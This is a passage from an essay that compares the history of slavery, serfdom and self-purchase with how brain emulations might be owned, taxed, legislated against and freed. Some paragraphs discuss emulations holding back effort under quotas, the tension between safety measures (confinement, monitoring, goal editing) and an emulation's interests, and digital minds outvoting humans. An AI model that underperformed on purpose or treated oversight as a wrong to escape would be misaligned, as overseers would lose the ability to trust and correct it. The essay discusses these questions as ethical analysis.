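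However, outnumbering the slaveholders is not enough to end slavery. In 1860 only about a quarter of white families in the slave states owned slaves. Many of the others hired slaves, sold food to plantations, hoped to buy a slave one day, or valued a system that ranked every white person above every black one. Slaveholders also held most of the seats in most southern legislatures. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of a state's slaves counted towards its seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders more power in Congress. If each emulation counted as even a small fraction of a person, a state could gain seats by attracting a data centre.

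### From a necessary evil to a positive good

Slaveholders had an obvious motive to vote for slavery, but many also seem to have believed it was right. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that power over others biases moral judgment, and that moral argument alone does little to correct the bias. Abolitionists, for example, appealed to the Golden Rule for decades but changed few slaveholders' minds. Anderson thinks people with power start to see an arrangement differently when others contest it in practice. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who had no scruples about working in the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

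Virginia only partly fits this. Before Turner's revolt, educated Virginians usually called slavery a necessary evil that they had inherited and could not safely end. The revolt forced them to debate slavery, but the debate also pushed its defenders towards a more extreme position. *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997), a Virginia Tech thesis, traces the change to an argument about property. Some delegates said that slavery endangered the public, so the state could take slaves without their owners' consent, much as it could take land for a road. Slaveholders who admitted that slavery was evil had no good answer to this, so slavery's defenders began to call it good.

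Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary in Virginia, still relied largely on practical objections when he reviewed the debate later in 1832. He valued the state's slaves at about $100 million, a third of its wealth. Just to stop their number from growing, Virginia would have to buy and ship away 6,000 people a year, at $200 each plus $30 for the voyage, or $1.38 million annually. But he also claimed that nobody on earth was merrier than an American slave.

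John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, called slavery "a positive good" in 1837, during the quarrel over antislavery petitions. He argued that in every wealthy society one class lived off the work of another, and that slaves were better off than most workers. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, developed the comparison in the 1850s, arguing that a factory owner could dismiss a worker who grew old or sick, but a master was supposed to go on feeding a slave. Fitzhugh concluded that slaves were in some ways freer than wage workers, and that many white people would be better off with masters too. Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed in 1851 that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania, and he recommended whipping to prevent it.

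In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott, a slave who had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live on free soil. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that black Americans, enslaved or free, could not be citizens, so Scott could not sue in federal court. He wrote that the founders had regarded black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect." Taney had freed most of his own slaves decades earlier. John McLean, one of the two dissenting justices, had also been a slaveholder, so whether a judge had owned slaves did not reliably predict how he would rule.

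Contesting slavery therefore seems to have changed minds mainly among people who did not live off it. Northerners and Britons became more hostile to slavery as the conflict grew, while white southerners developed a better defence of it. Anderson's evidence also comes mostly from one country. In Britain, where people read about slavery more often than they saw it, moral argument probably did more to change minds. Even so, her account gives little reason to expect that emulations would be freed, because an owner could pause any that contested its treatment.

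### The same arguments about digital minds

Defenders of slavery argued that slaves were incapable of freedom, that they were content, that the economy needed them, and that freeing them was too dangerous. Versions of all these arguments already appear in discussions of digital minds. In *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola expects a long and bitter dispute about whether AIs can feel and what rights they should have.

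The modern form of the argument from incapacity is that software cannot feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reply that one being can deserve more moral consideration than another only if there is a relevant psychological or social difference between them. So a being's material or origin matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. They also imagine surgeons replacing a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same job. No single replacement seems to take away the person's rights, so the wholly artificial person at the end should still have them.

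This reply would not have silenced Cartwright, who thought he had found relevant differences, but it turns the dispute into one about facts. The facts about slaves were plain, and the slave states' own laws depended on them. Legislators who had slaves hanged for murder and made it a crime to teach them to read knew that slaves could think. With emulations, the main fact in dispute is whether a copied brain is conscious, and an honest person can doubt that it is. The argument about replacing a brain bit by bit assumes that consciousness survives each step, which people who think consciousness requires living tissue will deny.

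One could also argue that emulations have less to lose than humans because their owners can restore them from backups. Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree, since if a being splits into five nearly identical ones and one dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic to them than the death of somebody unique. But they see no general reason to value artificial lives less. A copy that has lived for a subjective year since its last backup would lose that year if it died, and at Hanson's typical speed a subjective year takes under nine hours of ordinary time.

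Slaves who ran away contradicted Dew's claim that slaves were merry, so Cartwright attributed their flight to a disease. Owners of emulations could make Dew's claim true by selecting for docility or editing out the wish to leave. An engineer who found that wish in a copy might record it as a fault, much as Cartwright did, and might be able to remove it. Caviola notes that designers might also give AIs such narrow preferences that they would be happy to serve and would not mind being switched off. He compares this with genetically engineering people who want to be slaves, which would feel wrong even if they were happy.

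As for economic need, Caviola points out that companies could gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers, which they would lose if the workers owned themselves. Customers might not want to pay more, either. Fitzhugh's argument could also return with more force than it had in the 1850s, because a free emulation that barely covers its running costs could lose its place on a computer after one bad week, while a company could guarantee electricity to the emulations it owned. This guarantee would benefit them only if the company also promised to keep running the ones it no longer needed.

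### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Legislators in several American states have already passed laws against treating AI as a person, starting with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues there about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho's law (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023) forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, but leaves existing corporations as legal persons.

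Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), in force since May 2024, bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state from granting personhood to AI or an inanimate object, or recognising that either has it. The law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that campaigns for animals, asked a court to strike the law down, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

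Neither Idaho nor Utah defines artificial intelligence in these laws. A lawyer for an emulation could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, because engineers copied it from a human rather than designing it. The state would answer that a program on a server is either AI or an inanimate object, and that the law covers both. The state would probably win, since a judge who accepted the lawyer's argument would still need some other legal ground for calling the program a person.

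Ohio's proposal is much clearer. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, so it would cover emulations. It would declare them "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. They could not own property, and whatever they earned would belong to the person responsible for running them. Owners would also have to keep them under proper control. For an emulation, this would be very close to slavery, because its owner would control its work and earnings and the law would deny that it could feel pain. The bill was presumably written with chatbots in mind. The legislature had not passed it by June 2026, and Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists its last committee hearing as November 2025.

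Tennessee enacted a shorter but equally broad law in April 2026. The word "person" in the state's laws now excludes any "software program," according to the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that legislators dropped an earlier version, which would have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. The sponsors' reasons included AI candidates for public office and robots that companies had named as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

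Other states have not gone as far. North Dakota considered banning AI personhood but passed only a general definition of "person", as Liebman explains. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) suggests that it did not become law. The ban's sponsor, Cody Maynard, had argued that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

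Like Taney's ruling, these laws decide who can have rights by category rather than individually. But some of their sponsors have a good reason that Taney lacked. They want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. A corporation is a person only because the law makes it one, usually to settle who owes what to whom. The law recognises a human being as a person because of what that human already is, which brings basic rights, including freedom from slavery. A legislator worried about accidents needs to deny AI only the corporate kind of personhood, but Idaho and Utah deny it both.

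The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws and bills for having no expiry date and no procedure for considering new science. It suggests making legislators renew them every ten years, or review them if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. Legislators could repeal any of these laws by a simple majority, whereas undoing Taney's ruling took a war and constitutional amendments. But such a review would help emulations only if it happened before the law had created an industry of owners, because after that the majority might include many people who lived off emulated labour.

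### How many voters would live off emulated labour

About six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through a retirement account. If everyone who owned shares in a company that owned emulations counted as a slaveholder, slaveholders could easily be a majority of voters. But the richest tenth of Americans own close to nine-tenths of shares by value, so most of these slaveholders would have very little at stake.

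In the early economy, owners collect a surplus worth 9 percent of national income. If the government takes a third of that in tax, shareholders get the remaining 6 percent. The richest tenth would receive 5.4 percent of national income, and everybody else would share 0.6 percent. If each group has about half of national income, freeing the emulations would cost the richest tenth about 11 percent of their income and everybody else only 1.2 percent, which is less than the British gave up to end slavery. The danger to abolition would come from the richest tenth, who could afford to lobby hard against it.

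Public revenue could give ordinary voters a bigger stake in the enslavement of emulations than shares do. In this example the government collects 3 percent of national income from the owners. If it spent the money equally on everyone, the poorer nine-tenths would get 2.7 percent of national income, more than four times what they get from shares. People often propose a basic income to share the gains from AI more widely. If taxes on the owners of emulations funded it, it would also give every voter a reason to keep the emulations enslaved.

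A government could avoid this by taxing what emulations earn, whoever receives it. Freed emulations would then pay the same third that their owners had paid, and public revenue would not fall. This would not work if the government owned the emulations, because the whole surplus would be public money and voters would lose two-thirds of it when the emulations were freed. The tax would also make freed emulations taxpayers, and they would soon ask for a vote.

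### Whether freeing emulations would be dangerous

Slaveholders often said they would free their slaves if they could do so safely. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, because he thought white Americans could neither keep hold of it nor safely let it go. Dew borrowed an image from the British politician George Canning, who had compared a suddenly freed slave to the monster in *Frankenstein*, with a man's strength but a child's reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza begin their paper with a passage from the same novel, in which the monster tells its maker that he owes it justice.

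Freed slaves in the South did not massacre their former owners, but they did outvote them for a time. In South Carolina, where black people were the majority, they won most of the seats in the lower house in 1868. Slaveholders were therefore right to expect that they might lose elections, though this did not justify slavery. White southerners later took back power through violence and fraud.

Emulations could outvote humans by much larger margins. In a country with 150 million human voters, a billion emulations with one vote each would cast 87 percent of the votes, and anyone with enough computers could add another billion before the next election. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could then control taxes, benefits and the property laws that humans depend on. Even without elections, a basic income divided equally would shrink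 as more copies claimed a share, until each payment could run a program but not feed a human.

Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, people would change the rules, perhaps by making everyone share a single vote with their copies. They argue that similar rules may be fair for digital minds. But in Hanson's scenario, most emulations come from about 1,000 originals. If each original shared one vote with all its copies, a billion emulations would have about 1,000 votes between them, while humans would have 150 million. The rule would prevent emulations from taking over, but it would leave them with almost no influence. A compromise might give them a fixed share of the seats in a legislature, or a veto over laws on deleting and editing them.

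Some digital minds might differ so much from humans that different treatment would be fair. Shulman and Bostrom say this justification does not apply to emulations, because they are too much like us, and ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think some protection for humans could be a reasonable compromise. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans could live very well on 0.01 percent of its resources.

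Emulations raise other worries besides votes. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that makes an emulation called Emma by combining brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company adjusts her for the equivalent of millions of years before she can think coherently. Nobody could be sure what Emma wanted, and Bradley and Saad do not suggest simply releasing her. But the usual safety measures, such as confining an AI, watching it and changing its goals, could seriously wrong Emma if she has interests of her own. They conclude that developers should delay making such systems until they have solved this problem.

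An accurate copy of a well-known person would be less of a mystery than Emma, because friends could say whether they trusted the original. But nobody has ever run at 1,000 times normal speed alongside a million copies of themselves, so we don't know how even a decent person would behave. It would be reasonable to limit how many copies anyone may make, how fast the copies may run and which machines they may control. Governments could impose these limits on free emulations too, without letting anybody own them, keep their earnings or hurt them.

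Owners who warned of the danger of freeing emulations would be more convincing if they limited how many they made. Virginia's slaveholders worried for decades about the growing number of slaves, but they went on raising children in slavery and selling them to planters further south. A company that called a billion emulations too dangerous to free, and then made another billion, would deserve the same suspicion.

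## Emancipation for military strength in the United States and Russia

When eleven slave states went to war with the Union in 1861, they gave the federal government a military reason to free the people they enslaved. Also in 1861, Russia's government freed the country's serfs, after losing the Crimean War.

### From contraband to soldiers

In May 1861 three slaves who had been building Confederate fortifications escaped to Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. *DuBois's "General Strike"* (Oakes 2019) quotes the letters that the fort's commander, General Benjamin Butler, sent to Washington. Butler wrote that the rebels could hardly build their gun batteries without slaves, and that he badly needed labourers himself. He put the three men to work, and the government approved within days. By the end of July about 900 people had reached the fort.

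Butler called the enslaved people he was sheltering "contraband of war", meaning enemy property that an army may seize. This left open whether they would go back to their owners after the war. On 6 August, 16 days after the Union lost the first major battle, Congress passed the First Confiscation Act, under which owners who used slaves to support the rebellion lost all claim to them. Two days later the War Department told Butler to free the people he was sheltering. In December the Treasury secretary, Salmon Chase, argued that they would be more valuable as paid volunteers than as confiscated property.

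Early in 1862 Congress made it a crime for soldiers to help return fugitive slaves. On 17 July it passed two acts that allowed black men to enlist, according to the National Park Service's *Assessing African American Attitudes Toward the Civil War*. One of them, the Second Confiscation Act, also freed any rebel's slave who reached Union lines, whatever work the owner had demanded.

On 1 January 1863 Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared that all slaves in areas still in rebellion were free. He called it a "fit and necessary war measure." The Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum's *The Emancipation Proclamation* explains that he relied on his powers as commander-in-chief, so he could not apply it to states that had stayed loyal. Lincoln also wrote there that he sincerely believed it an act of justice, but he made no moral argument against slavery. Duke University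 Libraries' *The Emancipation Proclamation (1863)* records that the abolitionist Lydia Maria Child called it "merely a war-measure", while Frederick Douglass welcomed it. Abolitionists still needed the Thirteenth Amendment, because a later government might have argued that war powers ended with the war.

The Proclamation also opened the army to black men on a large scale. The National Archives counts about 179,000 who served as soldiers, a tenth of the Union Army, and another 19,000 in the navy. Nearly 40,000 black soldiers died. White northerners had their own reason to support black enlistment once Congress began drafting men in March 1863. Macmillan's *The War of Black Liberation* says they insisted that black men share the danger. The army still paid black soldiers $10 a month and white soldiers $13 until Congress equalised their pay in 1864.

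Kentucky supplied 23,703 of the black recruits, more than any state except Louisiana, according to the African American Civil War Museum's *United States Colored Troops History*. Kentucky was a loyal slave state, so the Proclamation freed nobody there, and its congressmen had helped to reject Lincoln's offer to buy the slaves' freedom. But a slave who enlisted became free, and from the summer of 1864 recruiters in Kentucky no longer needed the owner's consent. In March 1865 Congress also freed the soldiers' wives and children.

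Lincoln wrote that raising black troops "works doubly, weakening the enemy and strengthening us." When a slave left a Confederate planter and joined the Union army, the Confederacy lost a worker and the Union gained a soldier. Few other policies could have both effects, so freeing slaves appealed even to Union officers who did not care about the slaves themselves.

### Du Bois's general strike

The sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), gave the slaves most of the credit. In his account, they waited at first because the Union army might send them back. Once they saw that it would not, they left the plantations wherever the army came near and offered it their labour. Du Bois called this a general strike against the conditions of work. He estimated that it involved perhaps half a million people, and he believed that the 200,000 soldiers it eventually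 supplied decided the war.

Half a million was about one in eight of the South's 3.95 million slaves. Du Bois acknowledged that most of the others could not safely leave their plantations. The strike depended on the Union Army, since a slave who stopped work in central Texas had nobody to protect him from the overseer.

Oakes accepts Du Bois's main claim but thinks he misunderstood the North. Du Bois wrote that the Union ended up freeing slaves despite fully intending not to. Oakes replies that antislavery politicians had predicted for decades that slaves would run to an invading army. In the 1830s John Quincy Adams had already argued that the government could free slaves in wartime, and Republicans repeated the argument as the South seceded. Congress passed the First Confiscation Act when the fugitives at Fortress Monroe still numbered in the hundreds, which suggests that it was not simply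 forced to act.

Du Bois's account also has evidence behind it, since several Union generals sent fugitives back to their owners and Lincoln cancelled General Frémont's order freeing the slaves of rebels in Missouri. The two accounts are fairly compatible if military need explains when the Union acted, and the Republicans' dislike of slavery explains why they accepted freedom as a way to meet that need. The Confederacy needed soldiers even more, but its leaders were very reluctant to free anyone.

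### The Confederate law of March 1865

In January 1864 Patrick Cleburne, a Confederate general, proposed freeing and arming slaves. President Jefferson Davis told him to drop the subject. A year later the Confederacy was running out of men, and Robert E. Lee, its leading general, asked for slave soldiers and wanted to free those who served. Howell Cobb, a Georgia politician and general, objected that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong."

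On 13 March 1865, the Confederate Congress passed a law that let the president "ask for and accept" slaves from their owners as soldiers, up to a quarter of the men of military age in any state (Freedmen and Southern Society Project, *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers*). The fifth section left these soldiers enslaved unless their owners and their states agreed to free them (also printed in Baptists and the American Civil War, *March 13, 1865*). Ethelbert Barksdale, who supported the bill, pointed out that a slave soldier's pay could go to his master (Graham 2021, *An Act to Increase the Military Force of the Confederate States*).

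The army's rules of 23 March were more realistic about what makes a man fight. They accepted a slave only with his own consent and a paper in which his owner gave him the rights of a freedman. The Confederacy could therefore enlist a slave only if his owner volunteered to give him up, and few did. Richmond, the capital, fell 11 days after the army issued the rules, when only a handful of recruits had begun to drill. That was too little time to tell whether the law would have worked, but the debate shows how long a slaveholders' government could put off a measure that its own commander said it needed.

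### Why the tsar freed the serfs

Russian landowners had no legislature where they could outvote their ruler. Serfs owed a landowner labour or rent, and he could flog them, exile them to Siberia or sell them. Serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. Most other peasants lived on state land, had more rights and owed their dues to the government.

The tsar still had reasons to be careful with the landowners. In 1801 conspirators murdered Tsar Paul I, partly because he had tried to guarantee serfs a minimum of land. Serfdom was also still profitable (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, 2015), so the owners stood to lose money if it ended.

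Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56. General Dmitry Milyutin, later the minister of war, argued in 1856 that Russia could not modernise its army while it kept serfdom. A serf drafted into the army became legally free, and served for so many years that he seldom went back to village life. Other powers trained men for a few years, sent them home and called them up again in wartime, which gave them a large reserve and a cheaper army in peacetime. If Russia had done the same, every village of serfs would soon have contained free men who knew how to use a rifle. The government instead kept a huge standing army, and still ran short of trained men in the war.

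Historians disagree about how much this argument moved Alexander II, who became tsar in 1855. Russia did not introduce short service for men of all classes until 1874, so army reform was hardly urgent. Alexander's fear of revolt is better documented. In 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. Finkel and colleagues report that his private reactions to his advisers' papers express the same fear. The war had increased this fear, because serfs had left their estates after hearing a false rumour that joining the militia would free them.

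The manifesto of February 1861 gave the serfs personal freedom at once, but not the fields they farmed. A landowner could keep the land and go on collecting dues for its use, or sell it to the whole village. The government set the sale price by dividing the yearly dues by 0.06, so a household that owed 6 roubles a year faced a price of 100 roubles. The government normally paid the landowner 80 roubles of this in bonds, and the peasants had to settle the rest with him. The household then repaid the government 4.80 roubles a year for 49 years, a total of 235 roubles. The villagers were jointly liable for these redemption payments, and none of them could leave the commune, the village body that held the land, before paying off a full share. The government cancelled the remaining payments only after the revolution of 1905.

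In the north, the price peasants paid for land also charged them partly for their own ability to work. Officially they were paying only for the land, but the price was based on their dues as serfs, and because the soil was poor, they had earned much of those dues from crafts and trade. Emulations could face something similar if a government freed them and let their former owners set the rent on the computers they run on. The copies of one original would also be easy to make jointly liable, and a freed copy would have little freedom if it could not leave until a million others had paid.

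### Unrest and output after 1861

If Alexander hoped to prevent unrest, he failed in the short run. Finkel and colleagues coded 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle that Soviet historians compiled from police and government archives. They compared serfs with peasants on state and royal land, whom the 1861 reform did not directly affect. Anything that disturbed the whole countryside, such as a bad harvest, should have affected both groups.

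Among serfs, refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of emancipation rose by 720 percent in 1861–62 compared with the previous decade. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Among the other peasants, both fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. The government used more than 80 regiments to restore order, and after 1862 refusals among the former serfs dropped to about a fifth below their old level.

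The record of disturbances could be biased, because the Soviet historians wanted to find class struggle and because officials reported more often on the peasants from 1858. Finkel and colleagues checked for both problems. Refusals still rose by about 270 percent when they compared 1861–62 with only the three years before, and the pattern also held in the political police's records alone. The chronicle gives a cause for just over half of all the disturbances. Of the 387 that concerned liberation in 1861–62, 350 were about its terms.

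Landowners wrote most of those terms. The government had few surveyors and knew little about what happened on private estates, so it let each landowner draft the charter that fixed the peasants' land and dues. At the start of 1863, 73,195 charters were in force, and peasants had not signed about half of them. In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach argue that this result is common when a weak state relies on people with a stake in the old system to carry out a reform. A government that could not inspect private compute would similarly have to ask each owner how many emulations there were, what they had earned and what their hosting cost.

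The economic results were better. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces before and after 1861. Serfs ranged from 0.1 percent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev, so abolition should have changed some provinces far more than others. They allowed for each province's existing trend. They also used the variation left by Catherine the Great's seizure of church lands a century earlier, which had reduced the number of serfs in some provinces and which nineteenth-century landowners had not influenced. According to the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018), they estimated that abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent, farm output by 16 percent and industrial output by 37 percent. They also estimated that men born to former serfs after 1861 grew 0.78 centimetres taller than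 they would have under serfdom.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute much of the gain in farming to the end of the ratchet effect, in which a landowner could demand more grain from a serf who had grown more the year before. Serfs therefore had good reason to hide how much they could produce. Emancipation fixed the dues at once, and three-quarters of the gain came within ten years. Markevich and Zhuravskaya explain in a 2017 draft that productivity rose only in provinces where landowners had been unable to commit to stable dues. The transfer of land to the communes then cancelled almost half the gain, because many communes periodically redistributed the fields and a family that improved its plot might lose it. In the American South, output per person fell after abolition, partly because people worked fewer hours, so the Russian result may not hold elsewhere.

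The ratchet effect complicates Caplan's plan to find out what emulations can do by threatening a few dozen test copies. A copy that knew its score would become the quota for a million others would have the same reason to hold back as a serf, though a strong enough threat might overcome its loyalty to them. An owner could promise never to raise the quota, but the emulations would have trouble believing it. An owner who broke the promise could restore the workers from an earlier backup, so they wouldn't remember it the way serfs could remember how a landowner had treated their parents. A government that wanted more output could therefore gain by fixing the amount owners may take, as Russia did, and it could do so without freeing any emulations.

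### Whether a state would have to free emulations

A state frees bound workers when it needs willing service that their owners cannot or will not supply. The Union needed enslaved men to fight for it, and rebel owners were using them against it. Russia needed peaceful villages and trained reservists, and few landowners would have given up their serfs to provide either. The state must also be able to overrule the owners, which the Confederacy could not do.

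Governments would probably want emulated soldiers, engineers and researchers as soon as anyone could make them, and would want them to be loyal, since an enslaved engineer who hated the government could hide a fault in a missile. But a government that can copy workers needs very few volunteers. Suppose one person in a hundred would serve without being free. That would have been about 40,000 of the South's 3.95 million slaves, including children and the elderly, far fewer than the 179,000 Black soldiers the Union raised. In Hanson's scenario, it would be only ten of the 1,000 originals, but the government could make 18,000 copies of each, for a total of 180,000.

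A government would have reason to offer freedom when it needed a rare skill. If only one original in a thousand could design the missile, and one in a hundred would do it unfree, the government would on average have to search 100,000 originals to find one who met both conditions. It might do better to accept whatever terms the best engineer asked for before the scan, including freedom for every copy. It would have no reason to offer freedom to the millions of emulations who kept accounts or answered telephones. The U.S. government could not be so selective in the Civil War, because it needed most of the able-bodied men it could get.

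States have also found loyal soldiers without freeing them first. The Janissaries, an elite corps of the Ottoman army, were legally the sultan's slaves, but they had pay and privileges that many free subjects envied. Britain bought about 13,000 slaves for its West India Regiments from 1795 and did not free them until 1807. A government could likewise take emulations from private owners and keep them. Those emulations might live better, as peasants on Russian state land generally did, but they would still need the government's permission to stop working.

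A rival state might promise freedom to another country's emulations to win them over, but Lincoln's double advantage would mostly disappear, because the owner of an emulation that defected would still have its file. In a low-wage economy, the rival would already have plenty of workers but too few computers to run them on, so it would rather capture a data centre.

The rival could still use emulations that stayed where they were. Those who maintained its enemy's radar or knew its enemy's plans could do serious damage, and an offer of freedom might persuade them to do it. The rival would need few resources to reward them, since it could run one free copy of each helper. Each emulation would have to decide whether a copy in another country counted as its own escape.

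An emulation offered freedom would also have to decide whether the offer was real. The slaves who walked to Fortress Monroe could see Union soldiers on the walls, but everything an emulation sees comes through its owner's computers. An owner could send fake offers to test copies and delete any that accepted. If 99 offers in 100 were fake, an emulation that said yes would nearly always be talking to its owner. Russian serfs were suspicious even of the real manifesto in 1861, and some refused to believe the tsar had written it, but they could wait to see whether a better one arrived.

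## Self-purchase and gradual emancipation in Cuba and Brazil

The American and Russian governments freed millions of people within a few years. In Cuba, which Spain ruled until 1898, individual slaves could also buy their freedom in instalments, through *coartación*. Brazil first freed slaves' newborn children and then the elderly. It freed everyone else only after large numbers of slaves had started walking off the plantations.

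### Paying for freedom in instalments

*Coartación* comes from a Spanish verb meaning to limit or restrict. According to 64 Parishes, the practice developed in Cuba and spread to Spanish Louisiana. A slave and an owner agreed on a price, and once the slave made a down payment, the slave became a *coartado* and the owner could not raise the price. For a long time only custom protected the bargain. *El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos* (Varella 2011) reproduces the rules that Cuba's governor issued in 1842. An owner could not refuse a slave who offered at least 50 pesos. If they disagreed about the price, the owner named one appraiser and the *síndico*, a town official who represented slaves, named another. The rules did not cover the children of a woman who had begun to pay, and her owner could sell them like any other slaves.

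Coartados usually worked for wages away from their owners, handed over a set amount and kept the rest. They could also look for a new owner willing to pay the fixed price, which was valuable because some owners gave slaves no chance to earn money. In 1789 a priest in the town of Puerto Príncipe sold Joaquín, a 19-year-old valued at 400 pesos, for 200, because the priest's aunt had asked in her will for the price to be halved. Since half his price was already settled, Joaquín could work half his time for himself.

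Valentina, a woman of 24 in Havana, had a much worse experience in the 1860s. Her owner, a dentist named Vieta, had paid 600 pesos for her and took 17 pesos a month from her wages. When she brought the síndico 50 pesos, the appraisers valued her at 950. Varella explains that both were corrupt. The inflated price also raised the amount Vieta could take from her each day. On the balance of 900 pesos he could take 9 reales per working day, or 27 pesos a month, when even the best women day labourers earned only 6 reales a day. Had she been valued at the 600 pesos Vieta paid, the balance of 550 would have cost her 16.5 pesos a month at the same rate, about what she was already paying. She gave up the attempt, and the quarrel with Vieta went on for two years.

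According to Veeser's (2025) review of *Wage-Earning Slaves*, by Varella and the historian Manuel Barcia, the records are too poor to show how many coartados finished paying, but the two historians think almost all failed. Many owners made only verbal agreements, which slaves could not prove. Slaves who complained might have to wait in a public shelter, which hired them out and kept the wages they needed for the next instalment. Most of the opportunities were in the towns, where women worked as cooks, laundresses and seamstresses, and women probably outnumbered men among Havana's coartados. Blas Cagigal, who left a sugar plantation to work as a drover and stevedore, made a third of what he had made in the previous 28 years in just a few months.

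Better data exist for Louisiana, which Spain governed until 1803. Cole, in *Capitalism and Freedom*, cites a study of 1,921 manumissions under Spanish rule, of which about 23 percent were self-purchases. A court had to help set the price in about one in seven cases of coartación. American officials then abolished the right to sue for freedom, and manumissions fell by about two-thirds relative to slave sales. Other things changed with the government, but the fall suggests that slaves were much more likely to be freed when they had a right they could enforce than when they depended on an owner's goodwill.

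### The Roman peculium

Some Roman slaves had bought their freedom from a *peculium*, property that legally belonged to the owner but that the slave could manage and add to. *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome* (Koops 2020) describes how owners took most of the value of the slave's work, then the price of freedom, and often part of the estate when the freed slave died. Three-quarters of the funerary inscriptions in the city of Rome concern former slaves. This may overstate how many slaves were freed, because freed people were especially fond of putting up inscriptions and historians know very little about the slaves who worked in fields and mines.

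A Roman owner could take back the peculium, or accept a slave's payment and then refuse to free him. The historian Tacitus reports that a slave who murdered the prefect of Rome in AD 61 may have done so because the prefect had agreed on a price for his freedom and then refused to free him. Koops suggests that Roman lawyers worked so hard to make such promises enforceable, for example by involving a trusted third party, because of this sort of danger. Emulations would also need outsiders to help make such promises enforceable, but their owners would have less reason to fear violence from them.

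*At the base of Rome's peculium economy* argues that the peculium was mainly a benefit for free people who had sold themselves into slavery, because it would not have motivated captives enough. If so, Rome is a better guide to emulations whose originals negotiated terms before the scan than to stolen copies. Some legal scholars have suggested the peculium as a model for AI systems that trade on someone's behalf. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, replies that the law can already create such arrangements and that old slave law is a poor argument for them. Such a fund could limit an owner's losses without giving an emulation any right to buy its freedom with it.

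### Why an owner might gain

The economist Ronald Findlay published a model of self-purchase in 1975. Bodenhorn (2010), in *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, explains that the owner in this model uses both force and payments to make a slave work. The slave saves part of the payments and becomes free once the savings can compensate the owner for the lost income. Findlay used the model to calculate what share of a slave's life would be spent in slavery.

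A simplified example, ignoring interest, shows how both sides can gain. Suppose a slave has 20 working years left and, when driven by force, brings the owner 10 a year after all costs, or 200 in total. If the owner pays a bonus, the slave works better and needs less watching, and the yearly surplus rises to 16. The owner keeps 12 and the slave saves 4. After 15 years the slave has saved 60, which is what the owner would earn from the remaining five years at 12 a year, and buys freedom at that price. The owner receives 180 from the slave's work and 60 from the sale, or 240 instead of 200, and the slave gets five years of freedom.

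In general, if the owner keeps *k* a year, the slave saves *b* a year, and *T* is the slave's remaining working life, the purchase comes at a time *t* given by

*t*/*T* = *k*/(*k* + *b*).

A slave who could save only 2 a year, because the other 2 paid for a child's food, would have to wait a little over 17 years.

Bodenhorn points out that this leaves the slave almost nothing to decide except how much to save. In records of 745 people freed in Virginia, he found that men, taller people and people of mixed race spent less of their lives in slavery. He thinks more productive slaves earned their way out faster, although some of those of mixed race were probably their owners' children. Only about a tenth of Virginia's manumission papers mention self-purchase, so the model explains most of the others only if years of good service count as a kind of payment.

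Owners also had a monopoly, since only a slave's owner could sell that slave's freedom. Bodenhorn cites Cole's estimate that people in Louisiana who bought themselves paid 19 percent more than the market price.

### Whether manumission weakened slavery

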